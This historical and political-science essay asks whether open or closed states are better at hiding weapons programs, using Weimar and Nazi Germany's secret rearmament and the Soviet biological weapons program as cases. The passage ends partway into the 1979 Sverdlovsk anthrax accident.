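# How a state's political system affects its ability to hide a weapons program

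## The claim, the terms and the ways a secret program is found out

States sometimes develop weapons in secret because a treaty forbids the weapon, a rival might bomb the plant, or the government expects its own voters to object. A covert program is one whose existence or purpose the state hides, whether or not a treaty forbids it. How long it stays hidden depends on the technology, the terrain and how hard other states look. Many writers on arms control think it also depends on regime type, the kind of political system a state has, and that democracies are worse than dictatorships at hiding a weapons program. This claim mattered during the Cold War to American senators who had to vote on treaties with the Soviet Union. It matters again because some people now propose international limits on training AI systems, which the United States or China might break in secret.

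Dewey (1987) states the claim plainly in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. Dewey wrote that Moscow could learn much of what it needed to know about American compliance from the press, public debate and hearings in Congress, while Washington could have no such confidence about Soviet compliance. The US government's arms control agency had taken a similar view in 1976 of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes the agency as calling the ban difficult to verify, "particularly in countries with relatively closed societies".

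### The argument

Elections matter less to the argument than whether people inside the state can speak. An open state has a free press, an independent legislature and some legal protection for people who disclose wrongdoing; most democracies qualify, in differing degrees. A closed state controls its press and legislature and punishes disclosure severely. In those terms the argument goes like this, with the programs that test each step:

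1. A large weapons program needs many people and a lot of money, so many people know something about it. The Soviet biological weapons program tests how far a state can keep a large workforce quiet, and the American and Swedish programs test how far a government can hide the spending.
2. In an open state, insiders, reporters and legislators have ways to disclose what they know. Israel, India, the United States and Sweden all ran secret programs alongside an elected legislature and an active press.
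3. Foreign governments read what comes out and make sense of it. Germany's rearmament after 1919 is a good test, because Germany had a working parliament and a quarrelsome press for most of those years and neither after 1933.
4. A closed state lacks these outlets. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran test whether anything else takes their place.
5. So rivals catch closed states less often, or later. Single cases cannot settle this; it takes a comparison across many programs.

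The conclusion also holds only if foreign spies, satellites and inspectors do no better against closed states than against open ones, or not enough better to make up the difference. People who make the argument tend to leave this assumption unstated, and it is far from obvious. A government that cannot read about a rival's army in the newspaper has strong reason to spend more on other ways of finding out.

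SIPRI's chapter describes a "veritable glut" of open American information in the defense secretary's annual report, budget documents, hearings, trade journals that discuss hardware in detail, and leaks from people close to the secrets. Open Soviet sources held almost nothing comparable. Yet the chapter judges that the intelligence problems posed by a closed society "seem to be exaggerated", and cites William Colby, a former CIA director, who said American intelligence had managed over thirty years to get through the Soviet screen of secrecy. Colby had an interest in saying so. He was also talking about Soviet strategic weapons and forces, many of which a satellite can photograph, so his remark is weak evidence about anything that fits inside an ordinary building.

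### How outsiders learn of a program

Reporters work from leaks (unauthorized disclosures by insiders, whatever the motive), public records and what they can see from the road. Any foreign government can read their stories by buying a subscription. A military censor can block a story, or officials can privately ask an editor not to publish it.

Legislators approve the spending and can call ministers and generals to explain it. How much they find out varies widely, even among democracies. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) reports that many democracies have no dedicated defense committee, and that the strength of oversight depends on how many bodies conduct it, what they focus on and how far the executive controls them. Some legislators also prefer not to ask. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes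 that the wish to be in the know "is not all that great" among citizens or decision makers, and that officials who know the secrets sometimes regret having to bear them alone.

Insiders can reveal a secret program to the public or to another state. A whistleblower discloses what he or she believes to be wrongdoing, which is easier with legal protection and a free press. A defector takes what he or she knows to another state, and needs only to get across a border and be believed. A closed state can limit how many people know enough to be worth recruiting. SIPRI notes that in the early strategic arms talks of the SALT era, Soviet diplomats knew little about their own side's weapons, and their military colleagues were reluctant to tell them.

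Foreign intelligence covers human agents, intercepted communications and satellites. The US–Soviet treaties called satellites and similar tools "national technical means". SIPRI says neither side pressed to define the term, in the American case because a list would have revealed the sensitive tools. Satellites are most effective where analysts already expect to find something. Dewey writes that American intelligence missed the large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Washington considered a treaty violation, for about 18 months because it did not know to look for it.

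Inspectors can enter a site when a treaty or the state's defeat in war gives them the right. They mostly see sites that the state has declared or that someone else has told them about.

Physical traces are the evidence a program unavoidably produces, such as the seismic waves of a nuclear test, particles that drift downwind or a plant's electricity use. A country's political system does not affect the traces, but it may affect who can get close enough to collect them.

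### Suspicion, proof, exposure and punishment

"Detected" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about particular cases comes from mixing them up. A rival suspects a program when it thinks one exists, and has proof when it holds evidence that would convince others. The program is exposed when the public learns of it. Punishment, such as sanctions, an air strike or the end of a treaty, is separate from all three.

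A program can reach any of these without reaching the next. A government with proof may keep it secret, because publishing an intercept or a photograph reveals to the other side how it was collected. Allison Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call such problems "disclosure dilemmas". *Politics of verification* reports that nearly all the evidence relevant to the Cold War treaties was secret, so citizens had few facts by which to judge either the boast that satellites could read Soviet license plates or the long lists of alleged Soviet violations.

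Exposure also does not always harm the state that hid the program. *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (Clark 1983), whose full title ends with "So What?", is a memorandum in which President Reagan's national security adviser sent him a senator's article on what Soviet cheating implied. Four years later, Dewey complained that Moscow had faced almost no political or military consequences, and cited the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" Exposure can also come before detection or proof. A newspaper can expose a program that no foreign intelligence service suspected, and a politician can make a true accusation in public without proof.

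This matters for comparing regimes because a free press acts most directly on public exposure. Anyone who counts newspaper revelations will find that democracies leak, even if foreign spies learned of programs in open and closed states equally early. A fair comparison uses the same event for both kinds of state, such as when a program was suspected or when it was proven.

### Who believes it and who doesn't

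Political scientists have mostly approached the question indirectly, by asking how openness affects bargaining and war. Charles Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage" because outsiders can watch their politics. This makes it hard for them to bluff, deceive or launch surprise attacks, he argues, so other states can trust their promises. Kenneth Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, starts from Quincy Wright's older view that democracies are at a disadvantage in power politics because an opposition party exposes their internal divisions, while autocracies can hide theirs. Schultz accepts that a democratic government cannot easily hide domestic resistance to using force, but argues that openness also helps it, because foreigners have good reason to believe a threat that the opposition supports.

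Both books support the step from openness to disclosure, but they mainly show that a democracy discloses its intentions. Hundreds of politicians argue about whether a government will honor a treaty or fight a war, but very few of them may know where a plant is. Only a broad reading of Lipson's "cannot easily deceive" would cover a secret laboratory.

Michael Colaresi's work suggests that democratic openness may not extend to national security. In *Not So Exceptional*, a chapter of *Democracy Declassified*, Colaresi (2014) observes that Kant and Bentham championed open government but made exceptions for national security, and that present-day democracies have written such exceptions into law. Secrecy lets them anticipate and deceive their rivals and keep technology from them, as the United States tried to do with the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. But leaders may also use secrecy to hide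 failure or corruption. Colaresi's remedy is retrospective oversight, in which the executive keeps the secret at the time, and legislators, courts or reporters can later examine the records and hold somebody responsible. On this view, voters are willing to tolerate secrets only because of some of the same institutions that ought to make a democracy leak.

The evidence for this is indirect. *A Boom with Review* (Colaresi 2012) compared democracies using a statistical model that ranks contestants by who beats whom. It found that those with legislative oversight powers, press freedoms and freedom of information laws covering national security were more likely to win international disputes than democracies without effective oversight. This is not direct evidence that they keep secrets better. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) noted that, to its authors' knowledge, no one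 had yet shown that democracies with more oversight manage to act more secretly, and examined the question using data on military mobilizations that democracies had kept private.

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord doubt a different step in the argument, that rivals understand what they read. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarizes their 1999 article on seven crises between states, from the War of 1812 to the 1969 clash on the Soviet–Chinese border. Neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four led to war anyway, and openness often made the crisis worse. Their best-known example is the 1967 crisis between Egypt and Israel. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had so much Israeli political argument to read that he could find support for whatever he already believed. The press played up belligerent statements and reported a divided public, and he concluded that he could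 safely drag the crisis out. At Fashoda in 1898, when Britain and France nearly fought over the upper Nile, both countries had a free press, and each country's newspapers reported the other's hotheads.

Noise of this kind probably helps a state hide a weapons program less than it hurts in a crisis, because Nasser had to judge intentions in a few weeks, while an intelligence service looking for a reactor has years, and the reactor is either there or it isn't. Still, a true report can get lost among false ones, and SIPRI's chapter describes much of the American glut as "inaccurate, speculative or politically inspired". Governments produce noise too. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) studied India's dealings with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965 and found that a government's own bureaucracy can garble the messages the government means to send. Lord thinks transparency is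 good on balance, but warns that governments may respond to it by becoming more secretive.

### Measuring openness

Democracy and openness overlap but are not the same. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren describes how British, French and Swedish governments hid from voters the costs and risks of their nuclear programs, as well as the decision to pursue a weapon. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK) rates the United States as by far the most open of the nuclear weapon states, yet van Buuren reports that American nuclear documents are declassified after 57 years on average. According to an article from the CIA's archive, US officials were making 15 million decisions a year to classify something by 1985. Conversely, an autocracy may have many foreign agents, foreign suppliers and disaffected scientists with relatives abroad.

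Statistical studies need to score political systems numerically, and some of the usual scores suit this question better than others. The Polity project scores each country each year from −10 to +10 on how it chooses its chief executive, what limits that person's power and how openly groups compete for office. It has no item for press freedom. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts hundreds of questions and combines their answers with a model that corrects for strict and lenient raters. It rates media censorship and whether the legislature would investigate the executive separately, which comes much closer to measuring the outlets that the argument relies on.

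Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2017), in *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability*, study transparency itself. The index named after them scores governments by how completely they report economic statistics to the World Bank. It measures that kind of reporting well, but a government can report its inflation figures and still hide a reactor. Colaresi's data on oversight of national security are more relevant than any of these measures, but they cover only democracies and so cannot be used to compare open states with closed ones.

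### A formula for the chance of detection

Some simple probability shows what the argument needs. Give each channel i a detection rate λi, the expected number of detections per year through that channel, where "detection" means one chosen event, say proof in a rival's hands. If the rate is constant, the chance that the channel yields nothing in T years is exp(−λiT). If the channels are independent, the chance that all of them yield nothing is the product of those terms, so the chance of at least one detection is

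P(T) = 1 − exp(−(λ1 + λ2 + …)T)

This example compares two imaginary states with programs of the same size. The rates below are invented, and the example leaves out detection through inspection and physical traces.

| Channel | Open state, detections per year | Closed state, detections per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press | 0.03 | 0 |
| Legislature | 0.02 | 0 |
| Insiders | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Foreign intelligence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
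| Total | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Over ten years the rival catches the open state with probability 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%, and the closed state with probability 1 − exp(−0.7), or 50%. Over two years the figures are 26% and 13%. So the common claim holds if foreign intelligence does equally well in both places. If the rival works harder against the closed state and raises the rate of detection by foreign intelligence there from 0.05 to 0.13, the two states' total detection rates match and the closed state's advantage disappears.

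Neither simplifying assumption is safe. Rates change as a program moves from a few offices to a building site to a plant with a payroll. Channels also affect each other, as when a leak prompts a hearing or a defector tells analysts where to point a satellite. How closely a state holds a program affects every channel at once. Suppose half of the open state's programs are sprawling, with a total rate of 0.29, and half are very closely held, with a total rate of 0.01. The average is still 0.15, but the chance of detecting a randomly chosen program within ten years falls from 78% to 52%, and nearly all of the undetected programs are closely held.

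## Germany's secret rearmament, 1919 to 1935

Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles under both the Weimar Republic and, from January 1933, Hitler's dictatorship. The country, the treaty and many of the officers stayed the same, so comparing the two periods should show how political openness affects a state's ability to hide a weapons program. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the program grew enormously after 1933.

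### What the treaty banned and what the army did

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force, tanks, submarines and paramilitary organizations. The Allies set up the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission in Berlin to check compliance, with more than 1,000 officers and officials by HistoryNet's count. According to *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon 2018), much of the inspectors' work was wasted. They made more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, but many of the plants had advance warning, and the inspectors spent time on rumors such as one about baby carriages that workers could reassemble into machine guns. The Allies had also let the German defense ministry form a liaison group to deal with the inspectors, which shocked the group's own commander. His officers used the group to obstruct the inspections.

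The German army, the Reichswehr, moved its air program to the Soviet Union, where the Allied control commission could not inspect it. Its commander, Hans von Seeckt, began sounding out the Soviet government in early 1920 without telling his own government. The two countries made secret military agreements in 1922, and a German air school opened in 1925 at Lipetsk, about 300 miles from Moscow. The army discharged officers on paper, sent them to Russia under false names and reinstated them when they returned. It shipped equipment in crates marked as farm machinery and disguised aircraft as mail planes. A customs office at Lipetsk cleared parts so that they could avoid the normal points of entry, where they might be noticed. According to HistoryNet, the school trained more than 450 airmen in eight years and had 66 aircraft in 1929. The army also had a similar school for tank officers in Kazan,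 and in its letters it called the heavy tanks there "large tractors".

The Reichstag paid for the air program without knowing it. Gordon writes that each year the chancellor's office and the defense ministry asked for more money than they needed for items such as parts and labor, and diverted the surplus to secret work. A fair number of budget officials must have known about this.

### The law on disclosure

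The Weimar constitution protected the press only within the limits of ordinary law, which still included treason provisions from the time of the Kaiser. One of them made it a crime to publish news that the government needed to keep from other governments for "the good of the Reich". In 1923 the supreme court, the Reichsgericht, applied that provision to reports of treaty violations. It held that although Versailles bound the German state, German citizens owed loyalty to their own country.

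A journalist who exposed illegal rearmament risked a treason charge, but few went to prison. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, used the files of the prosecutors and ministries, and reports that the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, most of them against writers with communist ties. The Foreign Office had many of the other cases dropped or delayed, for a reason that Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief prosecutor, had given in 1922. He argued that a report of a hidden arms depot did Germany little harm, because the government could reply that it was trying to find such depots. Prosecuting the reporter would suggest that the government wanted the depot to stay hidden. In 1925 the ministries suspended all pending cases to avoid endangering the Locarno treaties, in which Germany accepted its western borders, or the planned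 departure of the control commission.

After eighty soldiers drowned in a ferry accident during an exercise in March 1925, Berthold Jacob wrote that many of them were short-term volunteers whom the army had recruited illegally. Prosecutors left the case against Jacob and his editor, Friedrich Küster, alone for over a year, until a new chief prosecutor revived it. In 1928 the court held that their claims were false but still sentenced both men to nine months in a fortress, because even a false report could give the Allies material against Germany. An amnesty the same year spared them. Tscheu adds that officials considered most pacifist reporting inexact, exaggerated or invented. Those officials had an interest in thinking so, but if they were even half right, a foreign intelligence officer reading the German press had to separate the accurate reports from many unreliable ones.

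### The Manchester Guardian, Scheidemann and the fall of a cabinet

On 3 December 1926 Frederick Voigt, the Manchester Guardian's Berlin correspondent, reported that the Reichswehr was secretly working with the Soviet Union. He described an agreement between the aircraft maker Junkers and the Soviet government to build military aircraft factories, plans for chemical plants that would make poison gas for both countries, and a Soviet ship that had sunk with a cargo of arms and ammunition. Far Outliers (2024), a blog of book extracts, reproduces this account from Frank McDonough's history *The Weimar Years*.

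The leak probably began inside Junkers. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a left-wing article from the time, mentions a Junkers memorandum that had been available for nine months before the story broke. The company had lost a lot of money on its plant near Moscow and had turned it over to the Soviets, so it may well have had a grievance. Voigt's newspaper was in England, outside the jurisdiction of the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court.

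Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat who had led the republic's first elected government, raised the matter in the Reichstag on 16 December, speaking for a motion of no confidence. According to The Spectator (1926), he said that officers had obtained money and war material from Russia, including gas bombs, and had recruited only from groups hostile to the republic. He accused the defense minister, Otto Gessler, of deliberately ignoring all of it. The chronology *December 1926* also records his charge that the army's leaders were evading the limit of 100,000 men. According to the news agency report *German Politics*, deputies shouted "traitor", and the Nationalists, the main conservative party, walked out. Scheidemann was much safer than a journalist would have been, because Article 36 of the constitution barred prosecution of deputies for what they said in the chamber.

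The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to answer the speech. The Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926), a cable printed in New Zealand, reports that the former chancellor Joseph Wirth defended the policy of securing the Polish frontier, which had led to most of the irregularities, and that a Communist speaker denied that the Reichswehr had any dealings with Russia. On 17 December the Reichstag passed the motion and the cabinet resigned.

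The Social Democrats voted against the cabinet partly to punish it for secret rearmament. The Nationalists also voted against it, but because they wanted seats in the next one. They got them on 29 January, in a new government under the same chancellor, according to the chronology *January 1927*. Gessler kept his post. The Auckland Star's *German Political Crisis* (1926) reported that President Hindenburg had warned the party leaders not to attack Gessler. The control commission left Germany two days after the new government took office.

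Germans probably learned more from the speech than foreigners did. The Spectator noted that British newspapers had been publishing such facts for months, but the German public had not seen them.

### The Lohmann affair

Captain Walther Lohmann ran the German navy's secret funds from early 1923. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an article based on captured naval and cabinet records, puts the total at nearly $30 million, most of it from the sale of warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Lohmann used the money to support a submarine design office in the Netherlands, the construction of a submarine in Spain, prototypes of military aircraft and a flying company that trained naval officers. He also tried to make money, with little success. He backed a company that would sell bacon to the British, another that would raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and a film studio,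 Phoebus, which received more than $2.5 million from him in three years. Lohmann had picked the only auditor, who had no authority to ask what the money was for.

Kurd Wenkel, a financial writer at the Berliner Tageblatt, was following the decline of the film industry when he met a former Phoebus director who had resigned in disgust. Apparently out of spite, the director told him about Lohmann and the loans the government had guaranteed. Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927. He thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right through patriotic films and did not know about the rest of the program. But he mentioned Lohmann's connection with a Berlin bank that handled most of the payments, and anyone who had investigated that connection could have uncovered most of the program.

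The cabinet prevented this. It silenced Wenkel by putting pressure on his newspaper, and Marx spoke to the party leaders himself. Two radical journals kept the story going into October but had no good sources in the navy. Lohmann had to retire on a reduced pension but was not court-martialed, because a trial would have drawn the publicity the government most wanted to avoid.

Gessler resigned in January 1928. The cabinet said he was taking responsibility for the scandal, while Gessler himself, according to TIME's *Foreign News*, cited ill health and a personal misfortune. The exposure thus led to a retired general, Wilhelm Groener, replacing a civilian minister. German History in Documents and Images' *The New Minister of the Reichswehr, Wilhelm Groener*, describes the appointment as the end of political control over the army.

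Ernst Schneller, a Communist, was the only deputy to tell the Reichstag that Lohmann had broken the treaty. He said correctly that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping, in preparation for a joint capitalist attack on the Soviet Union. The serious German newspapers did not print his allegations. The French news agency Havas did, without comment, and the foreign press missed the treaty violation. According to the CIA article, the American embassy's brief reports home showed little curiosity about Lohmann's motives. The article also reports finding nothing in the German Foreign Office's files to show that British or French diplomats had raised the matter. It considers it more likely that London and Paris chose to ignore the affair than that their intelligence services missed it, but this is partly a guess, because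 the article was written without the British and French diplomatic reports.

The affair led the government to run the secret program better. The cabinet set up a commission to approve every secret project, made up of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office. Illegal spending then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

### The Weltbühne trial

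On 12 March 1929 Die Weltbühne, a left-wing weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser. Kreiser wrote that a coastal flying section of the airline Lufthansa was really part of the navy, and that "Section M" at a Berlin airfield was its equivalent on land. He wrote that each had about 30 to 40 aircraft, not all of which were always in Germany. He also wrote that Groener had moved and renamed Section M so that he would not have to tell an inquisitive Reichstag deputy that M was also the first letter of "military". Some of this was already in the minutes of the Reichstag's budget committee from February 1928.

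The Foreign Office delayed the prosecution as long as it could, but it lost influence after its minister, Gustav Stresemann, died in October 1929. In November 1931 the Reichsgericht sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison. The press report *State Secrets* noted that nobody could publish the terms of the judgment.

The conviction had the result Ebermayer had predicted nine years earlier. The New York Evening Post argued that the court had in effect confirmed the accusation, just before an international disarmament conference. Kreiser fled to France and published accounts of the secret trial from there. Ossietzky stayed in Germany. He went to prison in May 1932 and was released in December under another amnesty.

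It is hard to establish how much the French already knew in March 1929, when Kreiser's article appeared. In *Für Carl v. Ossietzky*, the writer Tucholsky insisted that Kreiser had betrayed nothing, because the facts were true and the French knew them. Ossietzky's daughter argued much the same when she sought a retrial six decades later. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1992), turned her down because she could not show that the French had known the specific facts behind the conviction. One historian told the judges that the French military had followed every step of German rearmament, but he could not cite a document to prove it. Another concluded that the Allies knew of serious violations, especially in the ministry's dealings with aircraft makers, but not of the systematic plans for an air force, and that Kreiser's article had added some details. The only relevant French intelligence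 report either could cite was dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article appeared. The second historian's view seems safer, though he had to rely on the same secondary source because the French archive would not open its files.

### Why exposure did not stop the work

Lipetsk was busiest in 1931, when 300 Germans worked there. Tscheu dates the cabinets' growing support for illegal rearmament from 1927, after Scheidemann's speech. This support began under Chancellor Marx's coalition with the Nationalists and continued from 1928 under a cabinet led by Scheidemann's party, the Social Democrats. Paul Levi, a Social Democrat who defended Jacob and Küster, told the court that nobody in the party's parliamentary group seriously opposed illegal rearmament.

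Germany's rearmament program was exposed repeatedly, but exposure did not deter it because nobody was both able and willing to impose a penalty. This contradicts an assumption often made by people who think democracies are bad at hiding weapons programs, that the risk of exposure will deter them. Most German parties supported rearmament, at least quietly, and the courts punished the people who disclosed it. According to Tscheu, the Allied governments already knew about most of the violations and tolerated them to an extent. The control commission wrote in its final report that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything in its power to get around the inspectors. Gordon says the report had no effect in London or Paris because it contained no single conclusive proof. According to HistoryNet, the commission declared Germany disarmed in 1930, which is hard to reconcile with the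 commission's departure three years earlier.

The Allies imposed only one real penalty. In June 1925 they sent Berlin a list of its failures to disarm, which were their reason for postponing the withdrawal from the Cologne zone promised for that year. Stresemann had called the reports of secret arming "ridiculous inventions" in a Reichstag speech that spring, TIME reported. The note followed hundreds of inspections the previous autumn, and the Reichsgericht later doubted that Jacob's articles had influenced it. The one time the Allies acted, they had inspectors and troops in Germany and did not need to learn of the violations from newspapers.

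German diplomats feared exposure mainly for its effect on foreign voters. In 1926 the German envoy in Brussels warned that experienced politicians there paid little attention to the German press campaigns against the Reichswehr, but that the general public noticed them. In 1927 Stresemann complained that pacifist journals were encouraging the French to stay in the Rhineland. A government that wants to overlook a violation may find it harder to do so once its own public has read about it. Yet the Allies left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule.

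### After 1933

A decree of 28 February 1933 suspended the freedom of the press, and by July the Nazis were the only legal party. Reporters could no longer publish leaks about secret rearmament, and no opposition deputies remained to reveal them in the Reichstag. Carl von Ossietzky, whose magazine had exposed part of the program, died in 1938 from the effects of his time in Gestapo custody.

The lack of major exposures between Hitler's appointment and March 1935 is, on its own, weak evidence that anything had changed. The three described above occurred in the roughly eleven years between the secret Soviet agreements and Hitler's appointment, a rate of about 0.27 per year. At that rate, the chance of none in the following 2.1 years is exp(−0.27 × 2.1), or 57%. The steady flow of smaller stories in pacifist and left-wing papers also ended, which is stronger evidence of a change.

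Some of the tightening of secrecy began before Hitler took power. Gordon reports that the defense ministry classified its lists of officers in 1932 because they would have shown that Germany had more officers than the Treaty of Versailles allowed, including enough pilots for an air force. After the control commission left, the ministry also built airfields in parts of the country that foreign military attachés seldom visited.

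After Hitler took power, the British, French, Polish and Czech intelligence services sought precise information on German rearmament with much greater urgency, according to the New York Journal of Books' review of R. T. Howard's *Spying on the Reich*. They may have been making up for the loss of the German press as a source, but Hitler also frightened them more than Stresemann had. The Spectator Australia's review of the book describes Paris as "almost hysterical" about German rearmament even in the Weimar years, and says that distrust between the British and the French hampered their work.

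Britain and France learned that Germany was building an air force, but not how strong it was. In March 1935, shortly before British ministers were due to meet Hitler, the British government published a white paper criticizing German policy. Hitler postponed the meeting, claiming to have a cold, and soon announced both conscription and an air force that he said was superior to Britain's. Gordon thinks the air force's existence is unlikely to have completely surprised London and Paris. He writes that within months, British estimates of its strength went from too low to too high.

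A weak air force needs hiding because rivals might destroy it, but once they suspect it exists, they may be more cautious if they think it is strong. This helps explain why Hitler revealed Germany's secret air force. German officials repainted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays with fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. Gordon suggests that inflated estimates of German air strength made the British and French reluctant to use force. The Air Ministry in Berlin seems not to have been ready for the announcement, so the deception may have been partly improvised.

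Hitler also had less and less choice about whether to reveal the program. Under the republic, the aviation office's secret construction budget had been 10 million marks. By 1936, Germany's whole secret military budget was over three billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of the growth. An air force on that scale needs factories, airfields and thousands of workers, and training had moved from Russia to Germany in 1933. Probably no government could have hidden it for much longer, however tightly it controlled the press. The two years of dictatorship therefore can't show how well a closed state would have hidden a program as small as the one at Lipetsk.

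Lipetsk is a better comparison, because an open state and a closed one ran it together and both kept it secret. Its size, technology and dates were the same for both partners. Voigt's story seems to have come from a German company, and a German deputy accused the army in parliament. None of the exposures described here began with a Soviet insider. The Soviet Union had less to lose, since Versailles did not bind it, but the comparison still supports the narrower claim that a secret is more likely to reach the public through an open state.

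## The Soviet biological weapons program, 1973 to 1992

In 1973, the Soviet Union began building a secret biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. The program violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which Soviet diplomats had helped write, and foreign governments had no proof of it for about fifteen years. It is the strongest historical case for the claim that closed states are better at hiding weapons.

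### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban on germ weapons, took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A government that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Moscow at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. It changed its position in 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. In the same year, a top secret order gave high priority to modern biotechnology for military use and called for a new organization, Biopreparat, to develop it, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Zilinskas lists six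 factors behind the decision, including that the program would probably stay secret. Leaders who expected a leak within a few years might never have started. The closed political system may therefore have affected whether the program existed, as well as how long it stayed hidden.

### Biopreparat and its compartments

Biopreparat was nominally a civilian enterprise. Its cover, or "legend", was the Soviet Union's large existing industry that legitimately used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that the Politburo set up and funded Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974. He counts 52 sites and says real civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. The Defense Ministry ultimately controlled the sites and also kept its own biological institutes.

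Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from about 30,000 to at least 50,000. Davis gives the higher figure and adds about 15,000 people in the ministry's institutes. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the fullest history, puts the total for the whole program at 65,000. That equals the sum of Davis's two figures, so it may not be an independent count.

It is harder to say how many of these people knew what the program was for, but several thousand is a reasonable guess. Some of the 52 sites were workshops, garages or cover operations, and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, counts only 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens among the scientists. But Davis says that many of the scientists and technicians held a security clearance that marked them as part of a biological weapons program.

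The Soviet Union kept the program secret mainly through compartmentalization, meaning that each person learned only what his or her job required. Zilinskas writes that biological weapons had a higher classification than nuclear ones because biological weapons were about to become illegal. Access required a special "F clearance", which very few officers and officials held when the program was being planned. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know what the leadership had decided about using the weapons. But Biopreparat scientists picked up some of this information from military colleagues, at work or socially.

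Compartments cannot hide the purpose of the work from a scientist who is making plague resistant to antibiotics, so the state gave such scientists a justification. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism, but a scientist who believed the claim had little reason to become a whistleblower. The US government had unintentionally made the claim more credible. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 book, it ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s which falsely implied that it had a clandestine program.

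Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that this kind of secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a program, which hampers weapons work because it depends heavily on people learning from each other. According to a roundtable on the book at ISSF, a forum for security scholars, she found that secrecy and rigid planning led some Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedures for their own sake and even to fake results. The program still produced anthrax by the hundreds of tons, so a state with enough people and money can evidently produce weapons despite a lot of waste.

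### Why so little came out

The Soviet press published nothing about the program until censorship loosened under Mikhail Gorbachev. The first Soviet newspaper article to blame the military for the Sverdlovsk accident appeared in August 1990, more than eleven years after it happened.

The Supreme Soviet, the nominal parliament, approved whatever budget the party leadership gave it. Davis estimates that Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first fifteen years, a large sum for the life sciences but modest next to spending on nuclear weapons. Vitaly Tsygichko, a senior Soviet analyst, told interviewers that under Leonid Brezhnev even the Politburo left all decisions about buying weapons to the Defense Ministry. Soviet officers could read much more about American spending. Zilinskas describes a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals cited US defense appropriations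 documents, which they may have misread, as evidence of research on "genetic weapons".

An insider who wanted to disclose the program had nobody to tell at home and could not easily leave. The state decided who could travel abroad, and Soviet law treated fleeing the country as treason, which could carry the death penalty. According to the Arms Control Association's review of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, former staff described how the KGB placed its people in the program. The first person from the program known to have defected was Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who left in 1989. Any formula that gives each insider a fixed yearly chance of talking has to fit this record of one known defector in about sixteen years from a staff of tens of thousands.

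The Soviet Union's closed border probably did more than compartmentalization to keep insiders quiet. Soviet scientists were not unusually loyal. During the Second World War, the German army captured people who had worked in the earlier Soviet program, and its intelligence officers learned a lot from questioning them, much of it useful but some of it wrong. Emigrants brought out fragments of information in the 1970s and 1980s. A memorandum of September 1992 in the State Department's files summarizes what its author had learned over many years from former Soviet citizens who had worked in the program.

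Foreign intelligence agencies could learn little from overhead photographs. A plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the Soviets tested their weapons on a remote island in the Aral Sea. The agencies were also unlikely to find physical traces of the program unless something went wrong.

### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

The military institute at Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, produced anthrax at a closed base called Compound 19. In early April 1979 spores escaped and drifted over the southern part of the city. People who had worked in the program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. At least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

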